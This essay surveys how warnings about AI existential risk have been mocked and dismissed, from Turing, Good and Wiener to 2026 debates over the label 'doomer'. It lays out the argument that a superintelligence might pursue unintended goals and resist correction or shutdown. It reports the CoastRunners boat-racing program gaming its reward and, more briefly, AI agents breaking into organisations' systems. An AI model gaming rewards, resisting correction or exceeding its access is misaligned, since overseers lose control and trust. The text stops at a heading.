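# Ridicule of warnings about advanced AI, and why such warnings seem implausible

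## What are people being warned about, and what counts as ridicule?

Some AI researchers, philosophers and engineers warn that companies may build machines that nobody can control, and that everyone could die as a result. Others, including some AI researchers, find the warning wrong, premature, self-serving, tiresome or funny. These reactions are different, but people often shift between them, sometimes within a single paragraph.

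People who warn about advanced AI use a few key terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than any human in nearly every intellectual task. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that writers on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they prefer to reserve "existential" mostly for extinction. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) distinguishes existential risks from catastrophes that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people but leave survivors, while noting that war or collapse afterwards could still lead to extinction.

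In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade above 10%. People in the field call this kind of estimate a "p(doom)", which Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, describes as a nerdy way of giving the odds that the machines doom our species.

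### The warning, step by step

In plain form, the reasoning has four steps:

1. Developers are trying to build systems more capable than people.
2. Such systems may pursue goals that nobody intended.
3. People may be unable to correct them or switch them off.
4. The result could be a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction.

The worry about goals arises because it is hard to say exactly what one wants. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. A machine might likewise follow an instruction literally and produce something its makers didn't want.

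The worry about correction rests on a further claim, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. A system will reach almost any final goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. So a system with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist an engineer who tried to correct it. Whether it could resist successfully depends on how capable it is. People who warn about this often cite Irving John Good, who proposed in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly, with each improvement making the next easier, until it far surpassed people. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument, a system that far ahead could anticipate and counter human attempts to regain control.

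None of this requires the machine to hate anyone. The usual illustration is an imaginary "paperclip maximizer", which uses up the Earth's resources because the only goal its designers gave it was to make paperclips.

An AI could also cause a catastrophe without rebelling. Nielsen imagines a doomsday cultist who asks a perfectly obedient superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and to help release it. He thinks many people find the rogue machine implausible and then wrongly dismiss existential risk altogether. If he is right, jokes about robot uprisings don't address a large part of the worry.

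Critics have attacked every step. The psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligence is a single quantity that developers can keep increasing. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told *El País* in 2024 that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. According to Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *AI Risks*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects people to see the dangers coming and to have time to change course. Nielsen thinks the sceptics' best reply about the catastrophe itself is that institutions would prevent it, as they have contained most earlier dangers, by screening viral sequences, controlling laboratory equipment and using the police, with AI to help. He doubts that this would work for long. The dispute is open, but one need not settle it to ask why people laugh at a warning or shrug at it.

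### Five responses that people run together

To rebut an argument is to identify a premise or step and explain why it fails. Pinker does this in a letter that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker writes that any intelligent system is "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems but ...", and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. These are claims about how intelligence works, so other people can test them. Alexander replies with a finding by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variance in AI systems' scores on any benchmark. The finding suggests that capability in these systems behaves roughly like one quantity, but it has no bearing on Pinker's point about observation and experiment.

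People who want to rebut these warnings have trouble deciding which argument to address. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that they found "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unites the people who warn. They turned to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Someone worried for other reasons could find a reply to that book convincing and still be worried.

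Doubt about when AGI will arrive is separate from doubt about its dangers, and plenty of people combine long timelines with real concern. After many users found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan disputed the timing, declaring that imminent AGI "has been a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered, in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, scolds those who say AGI is near but also says that ten or twenty years to prepare would not be a lot.

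Timing can still affect what people should do now. In their survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) firmly reject the sceptics' position. They quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares detailed safety work on AGI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. His point is that engineers cannot protect people from a machine whose workings they don't yet know. Someone can accept this and still think the machine would be dangerous once built.

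Questioning motives shifts attention from the claim to the person making it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that talk of apocalypse distracts from data centres and AI weapons, "all as tech executives get incredibly rich". If executives profit from a warning, that is a reason to give their word less weight, but it doesn't affect the four steps, since people with no money at stake can give the same argument. Nielsen finds it "too glib" to explain either side's views by self-interest, since many of the worried have given up fortunes, and the unworried have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich.

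Indifference is harder to find in writing, because indifferent people seldom write about the subject. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026) comes close in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること* (roughly, "AI doom, end-times fascism, and living as an apocaloptimist"). After months of reports about AI agents breaking into other organisations' computers, the columnist admits to being too numb to feel surprise on hearing that AI might exterminate humanity. This is fatigue more than disbelief, though the columnist also suspects that company heads are calling for a slowdown to shut out rivals.

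Ridicule means presenting a claim, or the person who holds it, as laughable, in place of an argument or beside one. Under the blog version of Schneier and Sanders's essay, a reader named Vesselin Bontchev wrote only that he ought to publish something on the dangers of autocorrect and "how it can lead to the extinction of humanity". He made no argument that anyone could refute, though a generous reader could build one from his comment, perhaps that chatbots are only a fancier autocorrect and that text prediction cannot hurt anyone.

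Laughter without words is even harder to interpret. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx why activists worried about extinction have so little to do with the people protesting against data centres. The audience laughed. Wennerberg takes the laugh to mean that hardly anyone outside a small community takes the extinction warnings very seriously. That may well be so, but the audience could also have laughed because the question was awkward.

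Some jokes contain an argument. An old one compares fearing superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, which implies that the danger is remote and that dealing with it will be easy. Either claim could be false. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote one reply, that nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas developers are already putting enormous resources into more capable AI. The other side also uses jokes to argue. In 2017 Garfinkel and colleagues wrote a mock paper "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans, because size has many dimensions and no object is bigger in all of them. They were parodying the view that "more intelligent than humans" is a meaningless phrase. The parody works only if intelligence is like size in this respect, which a critic can dispute. A rough test is to remove the humor and see whether a claim remains. Each comparison with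 demons or fairy tales needs the same test.

### Laughing at the people, laughing at the machine

It also matters whether the joke is about the warning or the people giving it. Much of what Wennerberg finds strange is the manner of the people who warn. Wennerberg says Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of human extinction "as if it were a fun little factoid". Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, wrote a long, careful post estimating a maybe 20% chance that, within a year, AI would leave the reader dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed this would be out of their minds with fear and wouldn't be making charts.

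The behaviour is some evidence about whether the researchers are sincere, though Wennerberg accepts that they are. It is very weak evidence about AI. People who warn are received no better when they behave differently. Members of the protest group Stop AI have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, and Wennerberg grants that nobody doubts their belief, but adds that the belief seems to have driven them a little mad.

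Mocking an AI model's mistakes is different from mocking a warning about AI. GPT-2 and GPT-3, early language models from OpenAI, could not reliably say how many trophies are on a table when someone puts down two and then adds one, as Marcus pointed out at the time. In 2023 Pinker noted that the chatbots of the day could not work out that a person alive in the morning and in the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Such mistakes are easy to laugh at, and they are also evidence about whether developers are getting anywhere near human ability. But each is evidence only about a particular model at a particular date. Alexander points out that GPT-4 could add the trophies, and he says an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

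A silly mistake also doesn't show that a system is harmless. Alexander concedes that current systems are "spiky", better than people at many things and worse at others, so the same model can make blunders and do alarming things. After reading that OpenAI's agents had interfered with government websites, yomoyomo was tempted to ask whether the company was an international hacking ring. This is also a joke about AI, but it is funny only if the systems can do damage.

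### "Doomer"

The usual mocking name for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe is "doomer". Merriam-Webster defines it as "an extreme pessimist" and gives two earlier senses, a judge who pronounces sentence and a person who foretells bad outcomes, as by reading omens. In the 2000s, people on internet forums about the end of oil used it for members who expected society to collapse. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew "the Doomer" as a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, and the word spread from there into arguments about climate change. Merriam-Webster's editors think "boomer", as in the put-down "OK boomer", probably influenced the word too. In AI circles, people who want faster development use "doomer" against those who want restraint, alongside "decel", short for decelerationist.

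Most people who are called "doomers" dislike the word. Fortune (2025) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a podcast in July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". Many would rather call themselves advocates for AI safety, according to the journalist who interviewed 20 people in the field for Obsolete. They can fairly complain that the word is inaccurate. Merriam-Webster's editors say that a doomer often believes nothing can be done, but most of those 20 people were asking for regulation, which suggests they thought something could be.

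The Effective Altruism Forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* gives three further reasons to avoid the label. Outsiders apply it far more often than its targets adopt it. It turns an opinion, which evidence might change, into an identity, which people defend. People also disagree about its meaning. The writer had assumed it meant someone who puts the chance of doom above about 80%, but people at a party gave several other definitions. The post proposes "AI pessimist" for those who think a bad outcome quite likely, and "AI concerned" for those who think it possible enough to worry about. Some users of "doomer" answer that its targets have never settled on a name of their own, and that "AI safety" now covers people with quite different politics. That is a reasonable argument for using a short label, but it doesn't explain the choice of an insulting one.

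### Reference classes and base rates

Calling someone a doomer also associates them with earlier prophets of doom. One of Merriam-Webster's example sentences for the word is about Thomas Malthus and Paul Ehrlich, who warned that population growth would cause famine. Every continent now has more food per person than it did when the world's population was half as large. Many people reason, usually without saying so, that earlier warnings of doom were wrong, so warnings about AI probably are too.

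Two terms make that reasoning easier to examine. A reference class is the group of past cases used to judge how likely something is in a new case. A base rate is how often something has been true within that group. Suppose a kitchen smoke alarm has gone off fifty times, forty-eight times because of burnt toast, once because of a failing battery and once because of a fire. If the reference class is every time this alarm has sounded, the base rate of fire is one in fifty, and the sensible first guess is toast. Now the alarm sounds at three in the morning, when nobody is cooking. It has done that only twice before, once for the battery and once for the fire. In this smaller class the base rate of fire is one in two, although two cases are very little evidence.

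Both calculations use the same alarm and the same history, and differ only in the choice of reference class. People who group AI warnings with famine forecasts get a low base rate. People who are worried tend to choose other comparisons. Nielsen, for example, cites Admiral William Leahy, who assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off and said that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". That is a single case, so it gives no base rate. Famine forecasts can supply a longer record, but the two sides disagree partly about whether that record applies to machines that might resist correction.

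## How were warnings about machine intelligence received before 2023?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician and a founder of computer science, met disbelief almost as soon as he spoke publicly about intelligent machines. In June 1949 he told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of human intellectual work and eventually compete on equal terms. He added that a sonnet written by a machine would be better appreciated by another machine. A Benedictine monk wrote to the newspaper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. An editorial in the *British Medical Journal* repeated the sonnet remark and commented, "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously".

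Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, listed objections to the idea that machines could think. The second, which he called "Heads in the Sand", is roughly that thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so". Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought the feeling affected most of those who considered the question at all. He expected it to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value thinking more highly than others do and base their belief in human superiority on it.

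Turing declined to refute the objection. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and he suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls. So in this early exchange, the joke came from the person making the alarming claim. He had a fair point that the dreadfulness of an outcome is no evidence that it won't happen. But this only answers people who dismiss an outcome because it is dreadful, and Turing had no measure of how many did.

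Turing also had a kinder explanation for the disbelief. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, nearly all of them ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and concludes that machines must be like that. Turing compared this reasoning to that of English children who hear English all around them and decide that everybody speaks it and that learning French is silly. He recalled that a few years earlier, people were very incredulous when told the properties of digital computers without an explanation of how they were built.

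Turing (1951) presented *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* on a BBC radio discussion programme whose regular panel included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, so they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and compared this with Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In another BBC talk that year, he described the danger as "remote but not astronomically remote". He thought that even if turning off the power at strategic moments kept the machines subservient, people should feel greatly humbled.

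Readers have disagreed about how serious Turing was when he talked of machines taking control. His friend Robin Gandy said that Turing meant the 1950 paper as "propaganda" more than as deep philosophy, and remembered him reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, wrote in 2004 that the talk of machines taking control was no doubt "comic-strip stuff". In *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared Turing's remarks with recent warnings and thought he was gently mocking the fear, though with a serious edge.

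Turing made much the same argument every year from 1947 to 1951, which suggests that he wasn't joking. But he ended the 1950 paper hoping that machines would compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, so the prediction doesn't seem to have upset him much.

### Good's complaint about science fiction

Irving John Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In his 1965 paper, he called a superintelligence an "ultraintelligent machine" and its repeated self-improvement an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

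Good then remarked, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." He added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. He was about right that the point was seldom made, though there were earlier examples. According to a timeline of early warnings in Muehlhauser (2012), Good had described the same "explosion" in 1959. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published his own warning in 1960, and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel answered it.

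Good's complaint was that people rarely discussed the subject, rather than that they mocked it, and the neglect continued. He returned to the subject in 1970 and discussed whether people could simply switch the machine off. Apparently no article cited that paper for its treatment of superintelligence until 2012.

Good was not yet predicting disaster in 1965. His paper that year opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) and complained that Good had not followed his idea to its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.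 He suggested that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the idea's effect, because they were trying to write about the future in technical detail.

The twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so anyone who heard the argument later could reasonably point out that Good, its best-known author, had got the date wrong. His mistake is a reason to distrust his forecasts and confident dates from anyone else, but his reasoning about machines that design machines doesn't depend on when the first one arrives.

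### When "AGI" was an embarrassing thing to say

For years a researcher could lose standing just by proposing to build a machine with general intelligence, whether or not they thought it would be dangerous. This was partly because of the field's own record. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, found widespread over-optimism in the field's early decades. The first AI researchers believed that a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate these in chess and then apply them everywhere else. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years, and the program that beat the champion could do little else. After several such disappointments, funders grew wary and many researchers began to promise narrower results.

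Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, told TIME that when he interviewed job applicants he would talk openly about how soon AGI might come and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted, "because a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". More than twenty years ago he put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 50%. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading AI researchers, "thought I was pretty crazy having that prediction", he said. Hannah Fry, the host of a Google DeepMind podcast, recalled a time when people considered AGI, in Legg's words, "the lunatic fringe".

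His co-founder Demis Hassabis seems to have felt the awkwardness too. A magazine account reprinted by the Society of Petroleum Engineers describes him opening a talk in San Francisco in August 2010. He began to say that he would talk about approaches to building something, then paused, as if only just realising that he was about to state his ambition aloud, before saying "AGI".

These stories come from people who went on to run one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and successful founders like to recall that nobody believed in them. People who were called crazy and turned out to be wrong are rarely interviewed about it. People with less to gain provide better evidence. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who has little patience with fears of AI, co-organised a workshop on building human-level AI at a leading conference in the 2000s. In a letter to his readers, *Artificial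 General Intelligence*, he remembers that AGI "was a controversial topic back then" and that only a very small group of deep-learning researchers worked towards it.

In 2009 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, asked a panel of experts to respond to worries that people might lose control of intelligent computers. Yampolskiy, in a survey he wrote before the joint one with Ambartsoumean, quotes the panel's conclusion that it was "overall skeptical of the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors". The panel doubted both the intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The experts had reviewed earlier writing on the subject, and they weren't mocking anyone. Still, they attributed the worry to futurists and novelists, although Good, who named the intelligence explosion, was a professional statistician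 and had complained about this association 44 years earlier.

Until about this time, the people who hoped to build AGI and the people who feared it faced much of the same stigma. Anyone who thought general machine intelligence was a fantasy had no reason to distinguish between them.

### Bostrom, Shermer and the long chain of ifs

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the first widely read book to argue that advanced AI could be dangerous. Bill Gates supplied a quotation for the back cover. Bostrom wrote in the preface that he expected to have made many mistakes.

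David Krueger, a safety researcher who had entered the field during the deep learning boom, remembers that AI researchers widely criticised Bostrom's book and often dismissed it as "philosophy". Calling it that does not rebut its arguments. On a charitable reading, the critics meant that someone who has never built an AI system will probably be wrong about how such systems behave. That may be true, but a critic who believes it should be able to say where Bostrom goes wrong.

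Other critics did try to answer Bostrom, usually by describing how limited the AI of the day was. Those limits didn't contradict his argument, which was that controlling a superintelligence may be so hard that people should start work on it decades before anyone can build one. To refute that, a critic had to show either that the control problem is easy or that early work on it would be useless.

Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, did offer arguments in a 2017 article for his readers, arguing that AI is not an existential threat. His main point was that people who fear AI project human nature onto computers. He argued that a machine would need emotions such as vengefulness or greed to turn on people, and that no programmer would bother to include them. He cited Steven Pinker, who had joked in 2015 that AI dystopias give machines "a parochial alpha-male psychology".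 The argument behind the joke is that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Torres (2017) replied to Shermer in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*.

Torres answered that a bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city even though it has no feelings. This seems to refute the claim about emotions, but it doesn't fully answer Pinker's point, because it doesn't explain why engineers would give a very capable machine a badly chosen goal, or fail to notice that they had.

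Shermer also expected progress to be gradual, leaving "time enough" to see a superintelligence coming. Torres's reply to this point was weaker. It relied on Good's loop of self-improvement, which cars and most other technologies lack, but the two sides disagreed about how fast such a loop would run, and Torres conceded that no one really knows how probable it is.

Shermer also argued, as people still do, that every doomsday scenario needs a long sequence of ifs, and that a failure at any point would prevent the apocalypse. Long chains are indeed less likely than they feel. Suppose that each of the four steps of the warning has a 70% chance of being true, given the steps before it. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%. That is a good reason not to be certain of doom, but 24% would be an appalling risk of extinction. To get down to a negligible number, the sceptic has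 to show that at least one step is very unlikely, which means arguing about the steps themselves. The calculation also covers only one route to catastrophe, and blocking it would leave the others open.

### Why Russell's credentials didn't help

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, raised the danger on a panel at a major AI conference in 2013, before Bostrom's book appeared. This should have ended the complaint that only outsiders were worried. In April 2014, Russell, Stephen Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in *The Huffington Post* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last.

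According to Krueger, the machine-learning researchers around him dismissed Russell as a "GOFAI" man, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and deep learning was taking over. Journalists wanted to hear from its leading figures, Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, and Krueger recalls that all three played down the danger. He suspects that they didn't want anything to spoil their celebrations just as their methods were starting to work. This is a guess about motives, and it deserves no more weight than sceptics' guesses about the motives of people who warn.

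The "GOFAI" ("good old-fashioned AI") label is a more interesting dismissal than "philosophy", because an expert in older methods may well misjudge newer ones. But Russell worried about giving any very capable machine the wrong objective, and learned systems have objectives too. If anything, engineers find it harder to inspect what a neural network has learned than to read rules they wrote themselves.

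In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Russell later described how technical audiences reacted when they first heard about the problem. He wrote that he could see the thought bubbles, all beginning with "But, but, but...". Some people denied that the problem could be real. Others accepted it but said that it was insoluble, that there were more important things to think about, or that it was best not to mention it. Still others had an instant solution. Russell conceded that some of the denials had substance and that some of the quick solutions came close, perhaps by accident, to identifying the problem.

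Other critics were ruder. Yampolskiy collected the labels they had used by 2021, including "technophobic", "paranoid", "comical" and "mental masturbation". He credits several, including "AI weenies" and "nerd Apocalypse", to the web developer Maciej Cegłowski. But he also names Cegłowski as one of four people whose lists of objections he used in compiling his own, so there were real arguments among the insults. Yampolskiy is not neutral. He compares people who reject the risk to those who deny climate change, and he accuses them of doubting the consensus "of the AI Safety community". That consensus is weak evidence that the danger is real, because the people in that community chose to work on it.

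### Overpopulation on Mars and the Luddite Award

Ng made the joke about overpopulation on Mars in March 2015, at a conference held by the chip maker Nvidia. He was then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and his audience was largely engineers who used Nvidia's chips to train neural networks. He thought AGI was so far off that worrying about its dangers was a waste of effort, but he didn't find the goal itself ridiculous, given the workshop he had helped to organise.

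Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report that Ng also thought the "future is so uncertain" that nobody can usefully plan for such advanced systems, and that researchers should work on immediate and better-defined problems. This was respectable advice on how to spend a research budget in 2015, but it was weaker as reassurance, because someone who says that the future is very uncertain can't also be sure that the danger is centuries away. One reply quoted in the survey also uses Ng's example of Mars, comparing developers to people preparing to move the human race there without considering what anyone will breathe, drink or eat.

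In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours rapid technological progress, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who had warned of an AI apocalypse. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. The foundation singled out Hawking and Elon Musk, who had said in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon".

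The award was a joke aimed at the press and policymakers, but it came with an argument that frightening talk would erode public support for research that could make people richer and healthier. That argument is about the warning's effects, so it could be correct even if the warning were true, just as shouting "fire" can cause a crush in a theatre that really is burning. The prize's name was also a poor fit. Musk had recently given $10 million for AI safety research and had helped to set up OpenAI, and the foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that neither man was really a Luddite.

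### From mockery to a change of subject

Krueger says people became more polite about such warnings around 2016. That year, a group of researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and a leading machine-learning conference held its first workshop on the subject. Krueger thinks the paper and the workshop gave the topic some legitimacy. The paper's running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because nobody had told it not to. This example may have helped, since an engineer could work on preventing such accidents without having any opinion about human extinction.

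After that, Krueger says, other researchers mostly stopped mocking him openly and treated his topic much like any other. In a typical conversation he describes, he tells a stranger at a conference that he is trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. The stranger says that's cool and names their own speciality, perhaps computer vision. Krueger asks whether they are at all worried that AI might do this. The stranger says not really and goes back to talking about computer vision.

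Krueger felt that people were treating him like a cult member, politely changing the subject to avoid hearing about his strange beliefs. He admits that he still doesn't know what was going on. The strangers may have thought him deluded, but they may also have been shy or bored, or have assumed that the danger was real but somebody else's job. His memoir can't show how common such conversations were, because it is one man's recollection, written years later, and he badly wanted his colleagues to agree with him.

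Krueger also remembers Bengio moving from something like "this is nonsense" to something like "it's a valid concern", but one that only a few people needed to think about because there were more pressing problems. Both phrases are Krueger's paraphrases.

### The weakness of the machines

Most of these reactions, polite or rude, were based on the sound observation that the systems of the day weren't very good. A program that recognised photographs could not translate a sentence, and a program that played Go could not do anything else. People who believed in AGI said much the same. In December 2018 Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* relayed a VentureBeat report in which Hassabis, the head of a company founded to build AGI, said, "There's still much further to go." It was understandable that outsiders worried less after hearing this from him.

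Some of the believers' forecasts also encouraged sceptics. On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learnt rather than programmed. Eight years later, separate systems could do several of these things, but no single machine obviously did them all. GPT-2, one of the best language models of 2019, still made mistakes when asked to count trophies on a table.

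The sceptics described the technology of the time accurately, but to conclude that there was nothing to worry about, they also had to assume that machines would stay weak for a long time. That assumption now looks wrong. Hinton and Bengio publicly abandoned it in 2023, and by 2026 AI agents were breaking into the computers of real organisations. Critics can no longer dismiss the warnings by saying that AI systems are too weak to do serious damage, though they can still argue that these systems fall short of AGI or that people will be able to control future ones.

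Legg has kept his forecast date of 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gives even odds that by then there will be a "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects full AGI, capable of achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Whether his old forecast still holds may therefore depend partly on which kind of AGI one counts. He is also more hopeful than many who share his timeline. In 2023 he told TIME that he saw a 70% chance that researchers would know by 2028 how to make such systems behave as their creators intend.

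## Why are the warnings compared to vampires, demons and fairy tales?

People warning about machines used folklore before their critics did. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), gave a lecture in Chicago on automation. *Science* printed it the following May. Wiener explained his worries about learning machines with stories of an enchanted broom, a genie and a magic monkey's paw.

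In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) began with the man in the street, who assumes that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and concludes that people can always step in and change what it does. Many had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques" on that basis. Wiener's counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It chose its moves by giving numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and freedom to move. It periodically stopped playing to review past games and changed the weights to fit the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

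Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand everything such a machine did, but he worried that they would understand it too late. A driver who takes too long to notice a wall will hit it, even if the brakes work perfectly. Similarly, an off switch only helps someone who learns in time that they should use it.

Wiener thought programmed machines could carry out instructions as literally as magic does in stories. In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" a boy makes a broom carry water and cannot stop it. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer pays him exactly that after the son dies in the factory's machinery. Similarly, Wiener thought a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner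 with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped six months earlier. He also thought a military machine that had learned from war games might win on points and sacrifice the nation if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted.

Norbert Wiener's argument doesn't depend on magic. A machine acts faster than people can follow, and its goal only approximates what they want. By the time they notice the difference, they can no longer interfere. Wiener wrote that they had therefore better be sure they have given it the purpose they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

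One of Wiener's tales differs from the others because the danger in it is malice. In the *Arabian Nights*, the genie has sworn to kill the fisherman who frees him. In a 1949 essay, which Vice quotes, Wiener warned that the genie "will not willingly go back in the bottle" and that people had no reason to expect learning machines to be well disposed to them. In the original tale, the fisherman tricks the genie back in by pretending to doubt that anything so large could fit.

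### "A machine is not a genie"

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, objected to the conclusions Wiener drew from it and replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote, in a passage that appears in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, unless it malfunctions, produces only what people put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from those by rules the programmer wrote. Samuel thought that anyone who believes otherwise must either believe in magic or hold that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

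This is a rebuttal as well as a put-down, and nobody knew better than Samuel what the program contained. But Wiener's main argument doesn't require the machine to have a will, because the broom has no will and still nearly drowns the boy by doing what he told it to do.

"Put in" can also mean either specifying something directly or supplying the rules that produce it. Someone who writes a short program to calculate pi has put in the billionth digit in the second sense, without knowing what it is. Samuel wrote the rules by which his program adjusted its weights, and the program could still beat him with the weights that resulted. His principle can therefore be true of a machine that surprises its maker, and Wiener was worried about such surprises. Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are also compatible with the modern claim that a machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running.

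Wiener had invited some of this by citing Samuel Butler's prophecy that machines would come to dominate people, and by comparing intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who ended up managing their Roman masters. Both sound much more like a scheming genie than a broom. The press simplified his views further. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a newspaper clipping headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Arthur Samuel's answer would have seemed a good reply to anyone who knew Wiener only from that headline.

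Samuel didn't change his mind. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, seventeen years after Wiener's death, he drafted comments on one of Wiener's early papers. Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later views as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and thought that events had shown the fears to be "largely unjustified". That was a reasonable reading of the record in 1981. He also endorsed Wiener's statement, from around 1952, that the machine's dangers were only those of "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. On this the two men were closer than the word "paranoid" suggests, since choosing the wrong purpose is a human shortcoming. They disagreed about how likely people were to catch the mistake in time.

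A small experiment in 2016 showed that Samuel and Wiener were each partly right. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called *CoastRunners* and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hitting the same targets, while catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the course, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average. Samuel could have said that the program did only what its programmers had rewarded, and Wiener could have said that it won on points without doing what they wanted. The experiment involved only a game, and the programmers noticed the problem at once.

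### The demon and the man with the holy water

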